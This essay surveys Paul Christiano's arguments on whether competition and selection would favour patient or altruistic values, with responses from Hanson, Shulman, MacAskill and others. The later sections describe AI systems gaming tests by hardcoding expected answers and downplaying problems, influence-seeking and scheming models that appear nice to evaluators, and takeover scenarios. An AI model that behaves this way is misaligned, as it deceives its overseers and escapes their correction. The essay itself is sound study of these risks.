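# Paul Christiano on whether a competitive future shaped by selection would be good

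## The fear that competition would strip the future of value

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and he helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback. Since 2013, when he kept a blog called Rational Altruist, he has written about how long-run competition among people, organisations and machines would affect human values, and whether people today would endorse the values that survive.

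The worry is older than Christiano's work on it. It starts from selection, the process by which whatever gains resources or copies itself fastest comes to make up more of the future. Selection acts on values when what people want affects how fast their resources or numbers grow, and their successors want much the same things.

Suppose two groups start out equally rich and earn 5% a year on what they own. The first spends a fifth of its earnings on things it enjoys and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 4% a year. The second reinvests everything. The first group's share of the total falls to about 28% after a century, less than 1% after five centuries, and about one part in 14,000 after a thousand years, even though nobody in either group has changed their mind about anything. The first group is still far richer than when it began, and its shrinking share harms it only if both groups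 must draw on the same finite resources, or if the second can use its size to buy out or attack the first.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson sets out three conditions for such an argument: personalities must vary enough, they must stay stable enough from one generation to the next, and there must be enough generations. Coordination could stop this selection. Hanson's extreme case is a central government that holds every colonist to one standard personality for a million years. A single decision-making order at the highest level that can end competition among its parts is usually called a singleton.

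### Hanson on copied minds

Hanson thought that selection on values is real but slow among biological humans. Wealth has been rising for only about a dozen generations, and he expected the economy to keep growing faster than the population for some time. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he described a technology that would speed up this selection. An em, which he then called an "upload", is a software emulation of a particular human brain. Anyone who could pay for the hardware could copy one, fully trained, in the time it takes to build a computer.

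His example is an em who practises contract law. Someone offers to lend her the money for a second brain and body, and the copy would repay the loan from her wages. The lawyer has no strong feelings about having a double, so she agrees if the copy's life would be worth living after the repayments. Ems who reason this way keep agreeing until the wage falls to their minimum. Even a few of them, if they cannot conspire to hold wages up, are enough to push the wage for contract law close to the lowest that any one of them will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers may then be copies of that em.

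Hanson argued that wages would keep falling even though few people today would work for bare subsistence, because ems who refused such work would not multiply. The population would soon descend from the few initial ems most willing to live hard lives for low pay, and lenders would speed this up by seeking out such people as the safest borrowers. He did not expect ems to become as poor as possible, because an em who copied herself recklessly would multiply for a while and then lose ground to lineages that invested better. He thought selection would remove spending on "frills" that do not pay for themselves in long-run productivity. Ems would have few children, because copying adults would be a better investment. They would also lose much of their fear of death, and an em might come to regard the deletion of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

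The fall in wages does not depend on emulation. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* got a similar result from a simple growth model in which machines first raise human wages by complementing labour and later lower them by replacing it. His 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* argued from the limits to growth. If income doubled only once a century, a million years would multiply it by about 10^3000, but the galaxy has only some 10^70 atoms. Growth must therefore slow almost to nothing, while groups that want large families can keep outbreeding the rest. Hanson concluded that most of humanity's distant descendants will live near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it. He called the present a "dreamtime", a short rich period in which people can hold beliefs and values that do not help them to reproduce.

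Hanson found much of this acceptable. In the 1994 essay, total wealth rises, so ordinary humans who own diversified assets could stop working and still grow richer, though as "a rich but marginalized lineage". He argued that the poor copies would have chosen their condition, as parents choose the expense of children over leisure. He preferred taxing ems to banning them. In 2009 he added that the near-subsistence descendants would be "basically happy". This defence depends heavily on the copies' preferences, which selection has been shaping. A population descended from those who minded hardship least will tend to accept hardship. Someone who cares about the frills can grant that and still think the loss enormous.

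### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argued that even though space is vast, a race to settle it could consume most of what made it worth having. In this race, colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up industry there, and launch more seeds. Nothing can travel faster than light, and nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis that no one has reached, so each one goes to whoever arrives first.

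The core of the model is a short piece of algebra. Let R be the resources that a colony has available for making seeds when it launches them, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. Each colony then founds

G = R / (C × A)

new colonies. The leading edge of the wave belongs to whoever covers distance fastest while keeping G at 1 or more. Suppose colonists at the apparent edge managed a G well above 1. Some of them could leave a little earlier, or fly a little farther between stops, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead, and the apparent edge would turn out not to have been the edge. At the true edge G settles at 1. Each colony pours the wealth of its star into seeds, and on average one seed survives to found another colony. All the growth that might have gone into comfort goes into speed.

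Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would not stop to build lasting civilisations either, so long as they kept their ancestors' preferences, because they would be hurrying to catch up. In 1998 the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that the pressure might apply only at the borders of large regions, not in their interiors. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but granted that it would take a model to tell. The paper lists coordination among colonies and drift in their preferences as topics for later work.

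By 2008 Hanson thought there was at least a 5% chance that all his assumptions together would hold for at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He wrote that life at the frontier would be as tough as it has been for most wild animals and most humans in history, though colonists could still find value and happiness in it. He said he was neither praising this future nor warning against it, and that his attitude would depend on the realistic alternatives.

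### Yudkowsky on values that selection will not keep

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted much of the same evolutionary reasoning but drew a far darker lesson from it. In his November 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, he tries to explain why humans do not care how many copies of their genes they leave, and even invented contraception, although natural selection rewards only that number. He argues that early brains could not reason about distant consequences, so selection could work only by attaching rewards to things that happened to go with reproduction in the ancestral world, such as sweetness, sex, status and the pleasure of finding things out. When brains later became able to plan, they planned for those rewards. On this account, human values are the scattered by-products of a process that had a single criterion.

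A mind that cared only about reproduction is possible in principle. It would eat because food aids reproduction, and it would have no use for music. Yudkowsky thought that another billion years of natural selection might produce such minds. Humans have their present values because selection has not yet had the time, or the means, to replace the many separate things they find rewarding with the single goal of reproduction.

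In January 2009 he added, in *Value is Fragile*, that losing part of human values could be as bad as losing all of them. He imagined a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't dislike repetition, so it replays one optimised experience forever. Another mind seeks the feeling of discovery or love without caring whether it has discovered anything or has anyone to love. In a third case, all the discoveries are real but nobody is conscious of them. He warned, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes," because he thought a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth.

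These cases show that some omissions would ruin a future, but not that competition would cause them. An obvious rejoinder is that boredom evolved because it is useful, so competing minds would need it too. Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing between wanting novelty for its own sake and exploring to find something better. An efficient agent explores only as much as is useful, then repeats the best option it has found. Competition would preserve that amount of exploration, which may be far less novelty than a human would want. The essay relies on his earlier posts for most of the wider claim. Hanson commented that he had read and considered them all and still disagreed, and he asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky replied that the path to those values looks lucky only to creatures who judge it by the values it gave them.

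### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Both men assumed that unchecked competition gradually eliminates whatever does not help its owner compete. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, questioned how much it would eliminate as civilisations expanded into space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations beginning to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can. If the Locusts were bound to win nearly everything, little could be done about the waste. But if the two split the universe evenly without waste, the outcome might be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it to themselves.

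Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can wait, expanding at nearly full speed until they reach the farthest galaxies they can, and only then turning resources over to welfare. A self-replicating probe already has to store an AI system, star maps and a large library of technology, so directives about what to do afterwards might add one part in a billion to its data, and data would be a small part of its mass. Shulman guessed that the extra data might slow travel by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-year behind while the Locusts cover 10 billion light-years, far less than the random variation from uneven gaps between stars or collisions on the way.

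The speed penalty of one in a trillion is an illustration, so it matters how wrong it could be. Suppose the two home worlds are 10 light-years apart, the distance Shulman uses. The Locusts start 10 light-years farther than the Eudaimonians from the stars on the Eudaimonians' far side, so they get there first only if their extra speed makes up that distance. With a penalty of one in a trillion, this takes 10 trillion light-years. With one in a billion it takes 10 billion, about the scale of the race, and with one in a million only 10 million. The penalty could therefore be roughly a thousand times larger before the argument failed. That margin is comfortable if the Eudaimonians really need to carry only a few lines of instruction, but it would disappear if they had to carry anything bulky.

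The argument also depends on the race having a limit. In an endless universe, any speed penalty, however small, would eventually let faster probes enclose slower ones. Shulman pointed out that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so selection can act over only a few billion light-years. The Eudaimonians' goals must also survive the journey. Shulman argued that they could because a probe can compare redundant digital copies of its instructions and correct errors, which makes mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

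Early on, the Eudaimonians would also burn star systems for speed whenever this increased the total that ended up as worthwhile lives. But a faster probe gains less as the universe fills, because less unclaimed territory lies ahead of it. Nobody who cares about welfare has a reason to burn the last systems reached, which are also the most numerous, since seven-eighths of a sphere's volume lies in the outer half of its radius.

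Later work on long-range settlement gives another reason to expect weaker selection pressure. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so colonists must make many short hops, each adding a generation on which selection can act. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in work summarised in *Relativistic Colonization*, argued that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this approach with Hanson's model because direct settlement involves few generations. The paper also acknowledges that competition within a civilisation could still change the strategy.

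One reader of Shulman's post asked who would spend resources on sending happiness to distant galaxies when plain replicators would be easier to build. Shulman answered that a launch would take a huge mobilisation of resources, and that it would be hard to rally people behind a fleet of Locusts. The reader also worried that the probes themselves might suffer, and that running out of energy would be something like starving to death. Shulman thought any such suffering would be comparatively small, because a probe is mostly fuel, propulsion and shielding, with little room for computation. The reader conceded that he might have been too pessimistic.

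The harder doubt was whether settlers could defend a captured system without putting all its resources into arms and leaving nothing for welfare. Hanson had already suggested that they could, because interstellar travel takes so many resources that capturing even a moderately developed oasis would use more than it yields. He also allowed that long-distance weapons might let attackers destroy one with resources they could spare. Shulman accepted that military needs could spoil very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star over trillions of years, but thought that whoever held a system could at least use its resources quickly.

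Hanson largely agreed with the post. He commented that those who control much of the initial frontier can end up with much of what remains unburned if they first compete as hard as everyone else, and use an oasis for their own ends only after it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect competition there. That requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". One commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience. Hanson also referred Shulman to a passage of his 2008 chapter about colonists who stay put. There he argues that selection at the frontier works only weakly against leaving such settlers behind, so the character of the regions behind the wave depends on more or less arbitrary facts about whom the frontier colonists left there. This leaves room for the Eudaimonians but doesn't make it likely that anyone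 like them will be there. For that, people with such values must still hold a good share of the resources when the race into space begins. Christiano's 2013 argument that selection favours patience bears on whether they would.

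## Christiano's 2013 argument that selection favours patience

Christiano's February 2013 blog post *Why might the future be good?* concerns the very long run, because he expected most future people to live very far from now. He compared two reasons for hope. One is that future people will pursue their own interests and bargain with each other, and that a world that suits them will be good because their lives matter. The other is that some will be altruists who use their influence to make the world good.

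The choice between these views affects what to do today. Someone who relies on bargaining should care most about effective governments, efficient markets and whether people know what makes them happy. Someone who relies on altruists should care more about what future people will value and how much influence the altruists among them will have. Christiano relied on the altruists, whose influence he expected to grow. He thought they would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

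### Why selfishness has no built-in advantage

Christiano thought that the many people who expect evolution to reward self-interest and eventually strip away empathy were confusing what someone ultimately wants with what they must do in the meantime. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the altruist spends everything on making people happy today, she leaves the universe to her rival. She therefore has reason to gather and defend resources, or to join with others to stop his expansion, and to spend on happiness later. Shulman's Eudaimonians hold out against the Locusts in the same way. Christiano later applied similar reasoning to humans competing with AI, calling it the strategy-stealing assumption.

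History looks different, and Christiano offered two explanations. One, like Yudkowsky's account of human values, is that animals, including humans, rarely work back from distant outcomes, so evolution had to rely on short-range drives. He saw something similar in organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake grow aggressively, while those that want it only as a means struggle to grow without compromising their values. A consequentialist system, meaning a person, organisation or machine that works back from the outcomes it wants, would expand whenever expansion was useful. Christiano argued that selection among such systems would not favour some values over others.

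His other explanation is value drift, a change in values from one generation to the next that the earlier one did not choose. Parents cannot make children who share their values exactly. A foundation can expand only by hiring, and its new staff slowly pull its values back towards those of the population it hires from. Far-sighted people therefore have trouble passing on their far-sightedness, and selection cannot act on a trait that people do not pass on. Christiano thought that machine intelligence might change this more than anything else, by letting one generation set the values of the next directly.

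Without these two obstacles, the next generation would mostly reflect the people who cared most about shaping it. "What natural selection selects for is patience," Christiano wrote. Patient people care about distant outcomes nearly as much as near ones, so they invest instead of consuming and end up with more wealth. They may also have more children in order to influence the future, and may use their political power to shape the next century's government instead of winning today's disputes. Christiano expected narrowly personal preferences to die out eventually. He considered this one of the more solid predictions about the far future, though he allowed that something might block selection indefinitely.

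Selection for patience is also selection against giving now. Mati_Roy (2020) asked an online forum, *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism?*, and Nuño Sempere replied with the classical objection from biology that altruists use their own resources to provide benefits that go equally to other people's descendants. Christiano's altruists avoid this objection only by postponing their gifts. A donor who relieves poverty this year falls behind those who save almost as surely as someone who spends the money on luxuries, unless the people she helps come to share her values and use their new wealth to promote them.

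### How patient savers could inherit the world

As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that patient savers start with only 1% of the world's wealth, and that growth rates are again 5% a year for those who reinvest everything and 4% for everyone else. The savers own half of everything when

(1.05 / 1.04)^t = 99

which happens after about 480 years. After 1,000 years they own about 99%.

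A little value drift is enough to stop this. If each thirty-year generation leaves a quarter of the savers' wealth to heirs who would rather spend it, the savers lose their growth advantage and stay at about 1%. Taxes or unfaithful managers could have the same effect.

Christiano (2014) described a similar model in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* and called it "empirically untenable" for the world so far. He argued that the most important resources are people, and that nobody can control the next generation. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's output, because most output goes to wages. Governments may take some of that, and when the owner dies, somebody with different values will manage the rest.

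Christiano thought human-level machine intelligence could remove most of these obstacles. If machines did all the work, someone who owned 1% of them would also receive 1% of the income from labour. Owners could probably choose the values of new machines, and a machine that shared its owner's values exactly could manage the wealth indefinitely. The economist Philip Trammell makes the related point in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that accumulation by the rich makes incomes diverge only if capital and labour are gross substitutes, roughly meaning that capital can take labour's place. He follows the standard view that they have not been gross substitutes so far, but expects advanced enough AI to make them so.

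Once those with patient values held nearly everything, their shares would stop changing. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world, but Christiano thought that the distribution soon after human-level AI might last for a very long time. He also warned that during the AI transition, much of the influence might pass to machines with values alien to ours.

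### Whether patience has time to win

Wei Dai had already raised this problem in the comments on the 2013 post. He pointed out that people would have to build value-stable consequentialist systems before much more evolution took place, and give them the altruistic values that people still had by then. These systems would also have to beat, or at least survive among, short-sighted competitors subject to value drift.

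Christiano agreed that he had not addressed how values might change in the short term, "particularly during a transition to machine intelligences". He put the probability that people would manage it above 50% but below 90%. His main reason was that everyone wants the same outcome, and nobody could yet see the obstacles clearly enough to be confident they were too hard to overcome.

He conceded less about competition. He thought a competitor that cannot reason about the future would be weak in the long run and could win only through some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. Dai replied that many AI researchers seemed to prefer "heuristic soup" designs, which combine many rules of thumb, to systems that pursue clear long-term goals. He also worried that the value-stable systems humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if one of them could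 survive as a singleton. The savings example suggests that a small inefficiency would be enough, since a system would gain nothing from patience if keeping its values stable slowed its growth by one percentage point a year. Engineers might eventually fix this, but by then other systems might have taken the resources.

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar objection about timing in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They accept that patient people may gain wealth by saving more, but point out that this selection will not have time to work if people make the major decisions soon and those decisions persist. Trade could speed up the selection, because someone who cares mainly about the next few decades might sell a claim on distant galaxies cheaply. Patient people could then acquire much of the far future without waiting centuries for compound interest, but they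 would need secure property rights in things that nobody has reached yet.

### Patient fanatics and hesitant altruists

Fanatics can be patient too. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examined what happens when they compete with altruists, using the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate of the whole population. A group's share rises whenever it grows faster than average. If the only groups are altruists who care about the long term and people who do not, and the altruists always grow faster by some fixed margin, their share approaches 100%, though this may take a while. Crawford writes that altruists who start at 1% and grow 10% faster than the rest reach 5% within seven years, but by his equation they reach only 2% in that time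 and take about 16 years to reach 5%.

He then adds fanatics. Altruists start with 1% of the population and a growth rate of 1.5, fanatics with 0.2% and a rate of 1.8, and everyone else with 98.8% and a rate of 1. The fanatics overtake the altruists after about 5.4 time steps, when each group has 11% of the population. The altruists peak at 20% after 8.4 steps, when the fanatics have half. After 20 steps, the altruists are back to about 1% and the fanatics have almost all the rest.

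The result depends on the gap between the growth rates of 1.5 and 1.8. If both groups grew at 1.5, the altruists would keep their five-to-one lead and end up with 83%. Christiano's reasoning predicts equal rates for systems that are equally patient and capable and cannot convert one another. Crawford considers people who can change their minds, and he points to how fast Nazism and Maoism spread in times of fear and upheaval.

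Rapid spread in a crisis is not enough, though. In an appendix, Crawford imagines altruists who start with 5% of the population and grow by 50% each period, alongside ten fanatical groups that start with 9.5% each. Each period, a different fanatical group doubles while the other nine shrink by 20%. Some fanatical group is always outgrowing the altruists, but once each has had its turn, the altruists have more than 90% of the population. Crawford finds it rather implausible that one fanatical group would persistently outgrow the altruists, and equally implausible that altruists would persistently outgrow every fanatical group. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities here.

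Numbers matter less if a small group can seize power, and Crawford thinks fanatics are more willing to do that. He also argues that careful altruists may hesitate to act radically because they take the scale of possible harm seriously and know they could be wrong about the consequences or their own values. People who care little about the distant future have fewer such scruples but can still change it. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

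Altruists who hesitate need not lose their share of the world's resources, since patient savers spend most of their time waiting anyway. Waiting becomes dangerous when someone else can do something irreversible in the meantime. Christiano had allowed for this exception in his reply to Dai, but we cannot infer from selection for patience how common such opportunities will be.

### What the patient would want

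If patient values win and selection does not otherwise favour some values over others, the future depends on which long-term values people hold at the start. Christiano called this an empirical question he was not well equipped to answer, and noted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

Christiano thought people judged the far future in a more socially praiseworthy way than they judged their own affairs. He believed his own altruism came from a similar process, even if some might call this tendency a bias. Most people also seemed to want their values to improve with reflection and to dislike locking in hasty ones. Those with special concern for their family or nation still cared about fairness, and he thought wanting one's compatriots to flourish was not very different from wanting people to flourish. He concluded that, with successful bargaining, a mixture of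 humanity's long-term interests would be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not by a factor of 1,000.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that selection for patience would favour such benign preferences, because someone can be self-interested without discounting the future at all. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or wish to own galaxies as collector's items. Great wealth may not make such people generous: billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at 5%, but they give away about $50 billion. Christiano expected only preferences about a narrowly conceived self to die out, so a man who wants to fill the universe with copies of himself could do very well.

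The two writers also argue that a near-best future is a narrow target. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfying preferences can both support curing a disease. With far more powerful technology, the first might want to create undifferentiated bliss in minds with hardly any preferences left, which the second could find almost worthless. Reflection might drive them further apart, just as two walkers who start together but head in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

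A companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, so one serious failure can ruin an otherwise excellent world. If a civilisation gets each of ten factors 80% right, it achieves about 11% of the best possible value, close to Christiano's factor of 10. With thirty factors, it achieves about 0.1%, close to the factor of 1,000 that he thought unlikely. A critical post, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one. That seems a reason to distrust long lists of independent factors, since a civilisation that reflects well on one moral question will probably do better on the others.

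MacAskill's own estimate is much less extreme. He once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and later raised it to between 5% and 10%. The later estimate implies a loss by a factor of 10 to 20, which is surprisingly close to Christiano's figure. But MacAskill averaged over all futures in which humanity survives, including those where a few people seize power, while Christiano described what happens after people with long-term values bargain successfully.

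Much of MacAskill's remaining optimism comes from the possibility of trade. If most people wanted a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and a minority wanted to fill the other reachable galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both could get nearly everything they wanted. Bargains are harder to reach when both sides always want more resources and disagree about how to use them. Threats could be an even worse problem. If people devoted 1% of all resources to carrying out the worst threats they could devise, and harms counted a hundred times as much as benefits, the future as a whole would have negative value.

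### How much one per cent could do

Christiano's claim that altruists with 1% of the resources could create most of the value depends on self-interested people creating little value with the rest. He held roughly aggregative values, on which a world with twice as many happy people is about twice as good. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to ensure that those people can enjoy life. Christiano saw no law of nature that made productive beings happy, so self-interested people might fill the world with automation that experiences nothing, or with minds that crave survival but feel no joy.

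Moorhouse and MacAskill largely agree. Trade among people seeking their own gain has made humanity much richer, but it gives nobody a reason to create good lives that bring the creator no benefit. Some people might also profit from creating digital servants whose lives are bad. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* likewise warns that a society with mistaken views about population, or no views on it, could easily lose almost all potential value.

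Altruists with 1% of resources produce more than half the value only if their resources do over 99 times as much good per unit as everyone else's. They produce about 91% of the value if the ratio is 1,000 and about 9% if it is 10. Christiano gave no figure for this ratio. Brian Tomasik guessed on his site Reducing Suffering that someone who wants to maximise happiness would value a universe full of what most people want at less than a thousandth of one devoted to happiness.

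With a ratio of 1,000, altruists who control 1% of a world produce most of its value, but that world contains only about 1.1% of the value they could create if they controlled everything. That may still be an enormous amount in absolute terms, but it is far below what Christiano expected from a bargain among people's long-term values. Whether the survivors of selection are patient moralists or patient egoists could therefore matter about as much as whether they are patient at all.

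Christiano expected altruism to gain influence anyway, so he cared more about preventing disruptions than about spreading altruism, though he thought that spreading it faster might help prevent them. Christiano (2013) went further in *Against moral advocacy*, published that June, arguing that trying to change society's long-term values, for example by making people care more about animals, God or their ancestors, seemed far-fetched and would not be particularly desirable even if it worked.

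Christiano was replying to Tomasik, who had argued that someone with unusual values could often achieve more by winning supporters than by preventing human extinction. Tomasik reasoned that an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, but might increase the number of people with rare values by 1% to 10%. Tomasik later added a note saying that Christiano had persuaded him of the strategic value of compromise. He still welcomed arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they care about, but he now thought that purely promoting one's own values wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

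## Influence-seeking patterns and the conditions for keeping control

Six years after the patience argument, Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how people could lose their influence over the future without anyone intending it. He assumed that developers fail at intent alignment, that is, at building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

Part I of the post concerns goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not ways to help him work out whether he should. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and police would lower reported crime by hiding it, until people hardly steered society by their own intentions. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted this, because people have optimised for measures like these ever harder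 since the industrial revolution, and life has kept getting better.

### How training could produce influence-seekers

Part II is about influence-seeking patterns, Christiano's term for anything that acts to keep and expand its own influence. His examples include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to spread until they dominate a large system, unless competitors or deliberate suppression hold them back.

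Machine learning could create influence-seeking patterns by accident. Training tests enormous numbers of policies (rules that turn what a system observes into what it does) and keeps refining those that score well. Suppose one policy understands the world in detail and seeks influence for some reason of its own. Developers give more responsibility to systems that score well, so this policy will score well to gain influence, and its score alone will not distinguish it from a policy that only wants to do the task.

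Christiano did not know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. He was worried because a great many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. He took some comfort in the way training gradually modifies policies that already work, since a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to score well by seeking influence. But a more sophisticated system with a slightly mistaken idea of its goal could raise its score either by correcting the mistake or by seeking influence a little more, and training would reward both changes equally. Christiano thought it "very plausible" that influence-seekers would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

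Developers would then struggle to get rid of influence-seeking systems. If they give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. A careless test makes this worse, because influence-seekers will try hardest to pass it. By November 2026, Christiano was describing an early form of this problem in existing systems. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reported him saying that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that evolve under such tests, and found that deceptive beliefs could still take over a population when the correlation between test accuracy and true value was as high as 0.8.

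Christiano compared efforts to suppress influence-seekers to an immune system. These efforts work only while whoever is doing the suppressing has the better understanding of the other side. Once AI systems outthink people, people will have to automate the suppression, and the systems that do it may start seeking influence too.

The influence-seeker need not be a single model. Engineers who improve an automated company by trial and error are also searching over policies, and an influence-seeking pattern could spread across many interacting firms and programs. It would have more opportunities in a more complex economy.

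At first, influence-seekers would gain influence mostly by selling good services, giving sensible policy advice and looking harmless. Now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and disappears. People would generally understand the danger but find it hard to measure and expensive to reduce. If they handled the small failures well, they might never have a medium-sized one as a warning.

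Eventually, society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seekers would then have less to gain from good behaviour, because their position after a collapse would matter more to them than their standing with existing institutions. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could make some systems stop behaving as intended, which would worsen the shock and cause more systems to fail. Ordinary disasters can cascade in this way too, but the survivors of this one would share the world with powerful influence-seekers that they probably could not remove. Christiano also imagined a quieter ending in which automated forces ignore their generals' orders, and so do the forces the generals would use to restore control.

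Christiano regarded any precise version of the story as very unlikely. He assumed that AI would be in fairly broad use before control was lost, and said that with faster progress the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. He now takes the fast version seriously. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than 1%. In a Toronto lecture described in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

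### Which motives training favours

Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to make Christiano's open question more precise. Mallen's 2025 behavioral selection model treats an AI system's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", or computations that push the system towards some actions and away from others. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the system predicts will bring about a particular result.

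Suppose a system learns to write code and earns reward when its programs pass tests. Training strengthens the patterns that earn reward, and those patterns then shape how the system behaves in use. Several motives would do well under these conditions. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping the system's behaviour, and would give up some reward to do so. A schemer has a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and seeks influence to achieve it. A collection of narrow habits could also earn full reward. A system that only wants to write correct code may earn less than any of these, because some tests will be wrong and it will fail them.

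If several motives score equally well, some other factor must determine which one emerges. Schemers have an advantage because countless long-term goals would lead a system to seek influence. But a schemer must also work out that earning reward now will serve its distant goal. In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen argues that this extra reasoning may fade because the system never needs it during training. Mallen uses "fitness-seeker" for a system that wants reward, influence after training or something closely tied to them for its own sake.

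Training differs from the competition that Christiano described in 2013. In that competition, patient savers outgrow impatient ones because they reinvest, but in training, a system that pursues only its next reward can score as well as one that plans for the next million years.

Selection by developers may favour more patient systems. Suppose developers truthfully offer a system a large reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows they will retrain it afterwards. An influence-seeker refuses so that it can keep its influence. Developers who keep rejecting or retraining systems that visibly misbehave may therefore end up with influence-seekers or schemers, much as Christiano feared when he warned about selecting for systems that seem nice.

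In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen writes that current misbehaviour looks more and more like fitness-seeking, though it is still "somewhat incoherent". AI systems write the expected answers directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems with their work. This behaviour is consistent with a desire for reward, but a mix of learned tricks could also produce it.

Mallen considers most fitness-seekers safer than schemers. People could often easily give them what they want, and one that cares only about its own task would readily report another for misconduct. But their motives may not last. If a single copy of a system picked up a long-term goal, it could pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. Mallen also expects long-term goals to prevail as systems reflect on what they want, because a system that wants reward now has little reason to preserve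 that desire for later. This would again be selection for patience, among copies of an AI system instead of among people. Mallen concedes that it is unclear whether systems with long-term motives have the most reason to shape their later motives, and describes the whole analysis as speculative.

### What changed after 2013

In both 2013 and 2019, Christiano thought that selection rewards those who care about future influence. In the 2013 account, the competitors were mainly people, along with organisations and machines to which people had tried to pass on their values. The winners would be patient, but their values would derive from values people already held. In the 2019 account, a training process generates the competitors, and the winners may pursue goals that no human chose.

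This changes the significance of his earlier claim that selection among far-sighted systems does not favour some values over others. The claim meant that altruists need not lose to egoists when all the competitors had human values, but it also means that human values have no built-in advantage over goals that emerged by accident. An altruist and a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips may behave alike while both are building up resources, and differ only once one of them no longer needs to wait. *What failure looks like* explains how ordinary commercial development could create the machines with alien values that Christiano had warned about in 2014.

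### Hanson's objection from the economics of agents

Hanson (2019) replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists had been studying Christiano's problem for decades. When a person, the principal, pays an agent to act for her, she cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The agent may be able to earn more than the job would otherwise have to pay, an excess called an agency rent, and the principal gets less of what she wanted. Hanson thought it reasonable to expect both losses to grow roughly in line with the work, so if AI agents did twice as much for people, people would lose about twice as much to imperfect service but still come out ahead. He argued that Christiano's story requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that better agents leave people catastrophically worse off.

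Hanson knew of no economic research showing that smarter agents are worse for their principals, other things being equal. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more or coordinate more easily, when results are noisier, and when either side is more impatient or averse to risk. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet those agents still earn only modest rents. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to manage the kingdom. He suspected that the child would do better with more capable candidates, and he thought that anyone who believed AI would be radically different should show why.

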